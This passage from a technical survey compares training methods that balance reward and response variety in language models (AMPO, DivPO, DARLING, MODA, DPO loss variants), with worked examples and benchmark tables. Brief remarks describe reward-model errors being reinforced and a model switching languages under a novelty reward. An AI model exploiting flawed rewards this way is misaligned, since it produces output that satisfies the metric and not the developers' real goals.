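A reward-proportional target can give mediocre responses a large share of the probability, especially if there are many of them. Suppose one response earns a reward of 1 and a hundred others earn 0.1 each. Inverse probability scaling would give the best response 9% of the probability, for an average reward of 0.18. The ordinary target at β = 0.1 would give it 99% if the reference model assigned all the responses equal probability.

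The target of inverse probability scaling also depends on where zero falls on the reward scale, and a reward model trained on comparisons has no natural zero. In the three-response example, adding 1 to every reward leaves the ordinary target unchanged but moves the target of inverse probability scaling from 50%, 50% and 0% to 40%, 40% and 20%. The method therefore suits checks that give wrong answers a reward of exactly zero. MARA's threshold keeps mediocre responses out, but a response that barely reaches it gets the same share as the best one.

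Mistakes in the reward are more dangerous with these methods. Suppose the three-response example also includes a bad response, D, which has a probability of 0.001 under the reference model and which the reward model wrongly scores as 1. The ordinary target at β = 0.1 gives D a probability of only 0.14%, because D is so unlikely under the reference model. MARA and inverse probability scaling both raise it to a third. With 98 such mistakes instead of one, A and B together would get 2%. MARA cancels the KL penalty's protection against such mistakes for every response above the threshold. Real runs would move towards these targets slowly, because they would seldom sample D at first. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that more variety can preserve undesirable responses if the reward favours them or penalises them too little.

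Giving more weight to hard questions carries a similar risk. If a model can't solve a question but a checker wrongly accepts 1% of its answers, 15% of groups of 16 answers will contain at least one false success. When a false success is the only success in its group, MaxRL reinforces it about four times as strongly as GRPO would. A proof assistant makes such errors very unlikely, but a learned reward model is most likely to make them on unusual responses, which these methods favour.

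## Methods that choose which responses to compare

A response that never enters a comparison gets no direct reinforcement, so developers can also steer training by choosing which sampled responses to compare. In a common DPO recipe, developers sample several responses to a prompt, score them, and pair the best with the worst. This leaves out every response in between, including other good answers and other kinds of failure. Some methods add more failures to the comparison, while others look for good answers that the model rarely gives.

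### One good response against several bad ones

Active Multi-Preference Optimization (AMPO), which Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2025), in *AMPO*, tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compares one good response with several bad ones. For each prompt, the procedure is:

1. Sample 32 responses at a temperature of 0.8, score each with a reward model, and compute its embedding.
2. Take the response with the highest reward as the one to reinforce.
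3. Choose k of the other 31 as negatives, meaning responses to push down.
4. Update the model on the whole set at once.

The loss in the last step gives each chosen response a weight,

w(y) = π(y) × exp(α(r(y) − mean reward of the set)),

where α controls how much rewards matter. The loss is then

−log( w(best) / (w(best) + sum of w over the negatives) ).

Lowering the loss raises the best response's share of the total weight. The gradient pushes each negative down in proportion to its share. Suppose α is 0, the best response has a probability of 0.1, and two negatives have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. Their shares are then 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The update pushes the best response's log probability up by 0.8 units and the negatives' down by 0.6 and 0.2, so the more probable negative is pushed down three times as much as the other.

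The training runs probably used a somewhat different loss, because Gupta and colleagues report tuning two settings, β and γ, that don't appear in this formula. Both belong to SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses the average log probability per token. With that average and β at 10, a sixfold difference in probability between two 200-token negatives would change the ratio of their pushes by less than 10%.

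### Three rules for choosing the negatives

The simplest rule, AMPO-BottomK, takes the k responses with the lowest rewards. These may all show the same fault. AMPO-Coreset instead sorts the responses into k clusters by their embeddings and takes the lowest-scoring response from each. The third rule, Opt-Select, chooses the set of negatives that minimizes

cost = sum over responses of exp(mean reward − r) × distance to the nearest negative.

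The objective value is high when a poor response is far from every chosen negative. An integer program can find the set of negatives with the lowest value. A faster search swaps one negative at a time until no swap lowers the value, and Gupta and colleagues prove that the resulting value is at most five times the minimum.

A simple example, with embeddings as positions on a line, shows how the rules differ. Two nearly identical responses that invent a fact are at 0 and 0.1, with rewards of 0.1 and 0.15. An evasive answer is at 5, with a reward of 0.3, and the best response has a reward of 0.9. The cost in this example excludes the best response, as it does in the paper's code.

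| Two negatives chosen | Response left over | Its weight × distance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both invented facts (BottomK) | Evasive answer | 1.06 × 4.9 | 5.2 |
| Invented fact at 0 and evasive answer (Opt-Select) | Invented fact at 0.1 | 1.24 × 0.1 | 0.12 |

BottomK selects two negatives with the same fault and omits the evasive answer. Opt-Select selects negatives that show both faults, and Coreset would too if its two clusters separated the near-copies from the evasive answer.

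Gupta and colleagues trained models on prompts from UltraFeedback and tested them on three benchmarks that use other models as judges. One of these, AlpacaEval 2, has 805 questions and reports a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judges' bias toward long answers.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 26.9 | 7.93 |
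| Best against worst, with SimPO | 47.6 | 34.6 | 7.51 |
| BottomK | 50.8 | 35.3 | 8.11 |
| Coreset | 52.4 | 39.4 | 8.12 |
| Opt-Select | 51.6 | 37.9 | 7.96 |

On AlpacaEval 2, BottomK, which has no coverage rule, produced most of the improvement over best-against-worst training. Adding coverage raised scores by at most 1.6 points, which could easily be chance with 805 questions. On Arena-Hard, coverage added more, 2.6 to 4.1 points over BottomK. Opt-Select, the rule backed by a theorem, scored below simple clustering on all three benchmarks.

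### Covering failures is not the same as preserving variety

Gupta and colleagues describe negative selection as a balance of probability, reward and meaning, but none of their three selection rules uses the response probabilities that the algorithm passes to them. BottomK uses rewards, with distance as a tie-breaker, while Opt-Select and Coreset use rewards and embeddings. Probability affects Opt-Select only through sampling, because a common failure appears several times among the 32 responses and each appearance adds to the quantity that Opt-Select minimizes. Coreset takes one negative from each cluster, regardless of the cluster's size.

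The theorem behind Opt-Select assumes that suppressing a response also suppresses similar ones. Specifically, it assumes that if training reduces a negative response's probability to zero, any response at distance d from it can have a probability of at most L × d, for some constant L. Real training rarely reduces a probability to zero, and penalties don't always spread to similar responses. The theorem also exempts the best response from suppression, but in likelihood displacement, penalizing a similar response can lower the preferred response's probability too.

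Even with these assumptions, the theorem gives little reason to prefer one set of negatives over another. According to the theorem, the set with the lowest cost allows the highest average reward. But every set allows the same maximum, because the best response is exempt and a policy can give it all the probability whichever negatives the developer chose. In the example with invented facts, that maximum is 0.9 for both choices.

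Coverage does limit how bad a policy can be before it reaches that maximum, which is a better argument for coverage than the theorem. With L at 0.1, the evasive answer could have a probability of up to 0.49 under BottomK's choice, while the remaining invented fact could have at most 0.01 under Opt-Select's. If all the other probability went to the best response, the average reward would be at least 0.61 in the first case and 0.89 in the second.

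The optimum in either case is a policy that gives nearly all its probability to one response. AMPO can also lower the probability of good alternatives before reaching that optimum. Suppose the response at position 5 were an excellent answer with a reward of 0.85 instead of an evasive one. Opt-Select would still make it a negative, because the weighted distance it minimizes would be about 3.5 with the response left out and about 0.14 with it chosen. Rewards run from 0 to 1, so the weights of the worst and best responses differ by at most a factor of 2.7, which a large distance easily outweighs. Coreset has the same problem. If it sorted samples from the three-response example into clusters of A, B and C, it would take a negative from each, including a copy of B with full reward.

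Gupta and colleagues show that their coverage rules select more varied negatives, but they don't measure the variety of the trained models' responses.

### Rare good responses against common bad ones

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivPO, which instead favors variety among the good responses. DivPO keeps DPO's loss and changes only how the pairs are formed. It samples a pool of responses, scores them, and uses a number ρ to set two reward thresholds. At ρ = 30%, a response can be the preferred one if its reward is in the top 30% of the range between the pool's lowest and highest rewards, and the rejected one if its reward is in the bottom 30%. DivPO then picks the most unusual response in the top band as the preferred one and the most typical response in the bottom band as the rejected one. At ρ = 0, it pairs the best response with the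 worst, as DPO usually does.

If this pool included the excellent answer with a reward of 0.85, the top band would start at 0.66 and contain both that answer and the one that scored 0.9. AMPO would lower the probability of the 0.85 answer, whereas DivPO would reinforce it if it were the more unusual of the two.

However, the band depends on the lowest-scoring response in the pool. If one garbled response scored −3, the top 30% of the range would start at −0.27, so the invented facts would count as good responses. DivPO could then prefer one of them because it is unusual.

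In the three-response example, DivPO prefers B to C whenever the pool contains both. Two random draws produce that pair only 6% of the time, but a pool of 16 contains B 81% of the time and almost always contains C. Even a pool of 100 usually misses very rare responses, with only a 10% chance of containing one that has a probability of 0.001.

Lanchantin and colleagues tried three ways to decide which responses are unusual: low probability under the model, rare words, and another language model's judgement. With any of them, the choice of pairs can correct itself if training keeps sampling from the latest policy, but not if the dataset is fixed. Once B becomes more common than A, A becomes the unusual answer and DivPO starts choosing it as the preferred response.

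In the first test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to give a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation in a set format. Every correctly formatted answer received a reward of 1, so DivPO compared valid answers with one another and preferred the rarer. Lanchantin and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers from each model and divided the number of distinct values by the number of valid answers. The last column converts their averages back into counts, because the untuned model gave far fewer valid answers.

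| Training | Different values per valid answer | Valid answers | Different values, average of three fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 45.5% | about 1,100 |
| DPO, fixed data | 20.4% | 99.3% | about 2,030 |
| DivPO, fixed data | 45.0% | 98.7% | about 4,440 |
| DPO, new samples | 8.5% | 100.0% | about 850 |
| DivPO, new samples | 54.1% | 99.8% | about 5,400 |

Both DivPO rows used word frequency. DPO on fixed data reduced variety by the paper's measure, but the trained model gave more distinct values than the original because over twice as many of its answers were valid. DPO with new samples reduced variety by both measures. DivPO's advantage is too large to be an artifact of the measure, and it was greater with new samples, as expected if the choice of pairs is self-correcting.

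In the second test, the model had to list five words that could appear in a story with a given title. With ρ at 30% and model probability as the measure of unusualness, DivPO produced 74.6% more different words than DPO, but its reward was 6.4% lower. When the untuned Llama model turned these words into one-paragraph stories, the advantage shrank to 15%, and the reward was about 2% lower. At ρ = 1%, the stories matched DPO's in reward and almost exactly matched them in the number of different words. The diversity measures all count words or compress text, so they can't show whether the plots became more varied.

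### Multiplying quality by variety

Reinforcement learning can reward variety without forming pairs. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning (DARLING), which uses a trained classifier to decide whether two responses to a prompt mean the same thing. A response's variety score is the share of the other responses in its group that differ from it in meaning. DARLING multiplies this score by the ordinary reward and trains with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

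In a group of five copies of A, one of B and two of C, each A differs from three of the seven other responses and gets a reward of 3/7, or 0.43. B gets 1, and each C gets 0 because its original reward was 0.

| | Ordinary advantage, each copy | DARLING advantage, each copy | Ordinary total | DARLING total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (5 copies) | +0.25 | +0.04 | +1.25 | +0.18 |
| B (1 copy) | +0.25 | +0.61 | +0.25 | +0.61 |
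| C (2 copies) | −0.75 | −0.39 | −1.50 | −0.79 |

DARLING gives B over three times as much total reinforcement as A, instead of a fifth as much. Once the model stops making mistakes, A and B earn the same average reward only when each has a probability of 50%. This resembles inverse probability scaling, but an answer that appears once can earn no more than its original reward, which makes the updates less noisy.

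Multiplication also requires a reward scale with a meaningful zero. It works well with a check that scores wrong answers 0. But if a reward model scores a bad response −1, the product is lowest when the response is unlike all the others, so a common mistake earns more than an unusual one.

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real conversations. They counted distinct responses with NoveltyBench, a set of prompts that allow many answers.

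| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Distinct responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9 | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7 | 2.08 |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 52.6 | 2.28 |
| GRPO with unlikeliness reward | 45.6 | 3.53 |
| DivPO | 43.5 | 4.34 |
| DARLING | 55.2 | 5.49 |

More than half of DARLING's lead over GRPO in win rate came from dropping the division, which can magnify noise in a reward model's scores. Its lead in variety came mostly from combining the two changes. Dropping the division alone added 0.2 distinct responses and the new reward alone added 1.3, but together they added 3.4. For example, when asked four times for one shop that sells leather wallets, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered "Amazon" every time. After training with DARLING, it answered Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again.

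The variety figures are somewhat biased towards DARLING, because Li and colleagues trained its classifier on the same human labels as NoveltyBench's own classifier, so training rewarded nearly the same thing that the test measures. Mathematics is a more independent check, since correctness there doesn't depend on a classifier. Averaged over four competitions, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with DARLING had a pass@1 of 26.9%, against 23.4% with GRPO, and a pass@128 of 61.0%, against 53.4%. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the gains were 1.9 points in pass@1 and 10.2 points in pass@128.

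How variety is measured matters a good deal. When Li and colleagues rewarded unusual four-word sequences instead of different meanings, the mathematics model often switched languages or added remarks about how hard the problem was, and its pass@1 fell to 22.5%, below that of ordinary GRPO. Multiplying quality by variety mattered less, since adding the standardized scores instead gave a win rate of 53.2% and 5.23 distinct responses, close to DARLING's results.

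### A different role for each answer

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MODA, which trains one model to answer under six numbered roles. The system prompt gives only the role's number ("You are role 1") and doesn't describe a personality. All six roles answer the same question, and each response earns a variety bonus of (1 − s)/2, where s is its cosine similarity to the most similar other response. Two nearly identical responses therefore earn almost no bonus, even if the other four are all different. In the same case, DARLING would give each of the two four fifths of its ordinary reward.

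MODA pays the bonus only if a response's quality reaches a threshold. To set it, the researchers score five responses from the original model and compute

threshold = lowest score + α × (highest score − average score).

If the scores are spread evenly around their average and α is 1, the threshold is the average. A smaller α lets through responses that are worse than the original model's average. MODA also adds a separate reward for quality and penalties for excessive length, switching languages and formatting tricks.

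Training with roles can teach the model to answer A nearly every time in role 1 and B nearly every time in role 2, so each role is predictable but the answers vary across roles. Without a role in the prompt, the model is meant to behave normally, and it may still answer A almost every time. MODA thus makes rare answers available on request, while DivPO and DARLING are designed to make them more common in ordinary use.

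The paper's title comes from a test in which the researchers asked Qwen3-8B for a shade of blue 100 times. The original model named 18 different shades, and MODA named 40 using its roles. The table gives broader results for the same model with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. Infinite-Chat contains open-ended questions, and PreScience asks for a new research idea based on earlier papers. The last column shows average accuracy on seven general tests, taken without roles.

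| Training | Infinite-Chat, embedding distance | PreScience, embedding distance | PreScience, quality | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.132 | 0.155 | 4.25 | 62.9% |
| DARLING, same training prompts | 0.203 | 0.541 | 2.33 | 57.9% |
| DivPO | 0.274 | 0.233 | 3.96 | 66.2% |
| MODA | 0.482 | 0.176 | 3.96 | 73.2% |

MODA did much better than the others on Infinite-Chat, but it barely increased variety on PreScience. DARLING's research ideas on PreScience were very varied but much lower in quality. All methods received the numbered roles in the tests of variety, although only MODA had trained with them. Roles alone don't explain the result, since MODA's responses were 77% more varied by embedding distance than those of the original model with the same roles.

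The gain on general tests is harder to interpret. Two multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, account for about five sixths of it, while accuracy on school mathematics rose by only 2.2 points. With reasoning turned on, the average rose only from 75.8% to 76.8%.

MODA can also increase variety too much. With reasoning on, the average embedding distance on Infinite-Chat reached 0.909, where 1 means the texts have nothing in common. On NoveltyBench, the same model's quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39. The quality threshold evidently didn't prevent this. Training on the variety bonus alone was worse, and accuracy collapsed when the model used its roles. Adding the quality and variety scores together also worked badly in these experiments. A small weight on variety had little effect, and larger weights reduced accuracy under the roles. Li and colleagues had more success with addition,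 perhaps because they put both scores on the same scale first.

DARLING beat DivPO on both quality and variety in the tests by Li and colleagues, but DivPO usually did better in *Forty Shades of Blue*. The two papers used different models, training prompts and measures of variety. Each paper's new method had its clearest lead on a measure close to its own reward. Averaged over four tasks, MODA's embedding distance was 0.419 and DARLING's was 0.312, but a classifier that compared meanings scored them almost equally, at 0.482 and 0.477.

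### Changing the loss instead

Researchers have also proposed many changes to DPO's loss, which would be simpler to adopt than new ways of choosing responses. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports the largest controlled comparison of these changes. It covers plain DPO and 19 other losses, each used to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model five times on the GSM8K mathematics problems. None of the 19 beat plain DPO by a statistically significant margin.

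| Loss | Accuracy on GSM8K | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| DPO | 49.8% | – | – |
| SimPO | 38.2% | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

With 19 comparisons, Li required a p-value below 0.0026. Only SimPO met that threshold, and it performed worse. That result does not establish that the other losses are equally good. According to the paper, the design had an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, but that can't be right if a four-point difference was not significant. The repetitions were also weakened by a software fault that kept the data in the same order when the random seed changed. As a result, for 12 of the losses, all five runs ended with exactly the same training loss.

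The ranking also depended on model size. In a smaller comparison with a 7-billion-parameter model, SimPO came first, at 85.8% against 83.9% for DPO, partly because its answers followed the required format more reliably. AMPO's best-against-worst baseline used SimPO on a model of similar size, so SimPO's weak result at 1.5 billion parameters is no reason to dismiss that baseline.

Li measured accuracy with one answer per problem, always taking the most likely token, so the comparison did not measure variety. A change to the loss could affect which correct answers the model gives without changing its accuracy. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization*, added an entropy term to DPO for agents that fix software bugs. This term changes the target in the same way as Slocum and colleagues' separate entropy weight. Yu and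 colleagues report that the agents' attempts stayed more varied than with plain DPO, and that the agents solved more problems when they could make several attempts and submit the best.

Because Li kept the preference pairs fixed, the comparison also doesn't test whether choosing better pairs would help. DivPO's comparison with DPO kept the loss fixed and changed the pairs, which had a large effect on variety. In Li's experiments, the biggest gain over DPO at 1.5 billion parameters came from a version of GRPO that sampled new responses during training. It reached 58.0%, compared with 49.1% for DPO in the same set of runs. GRPO also uses a different loss, so fresh samples may not account for the whole difference.
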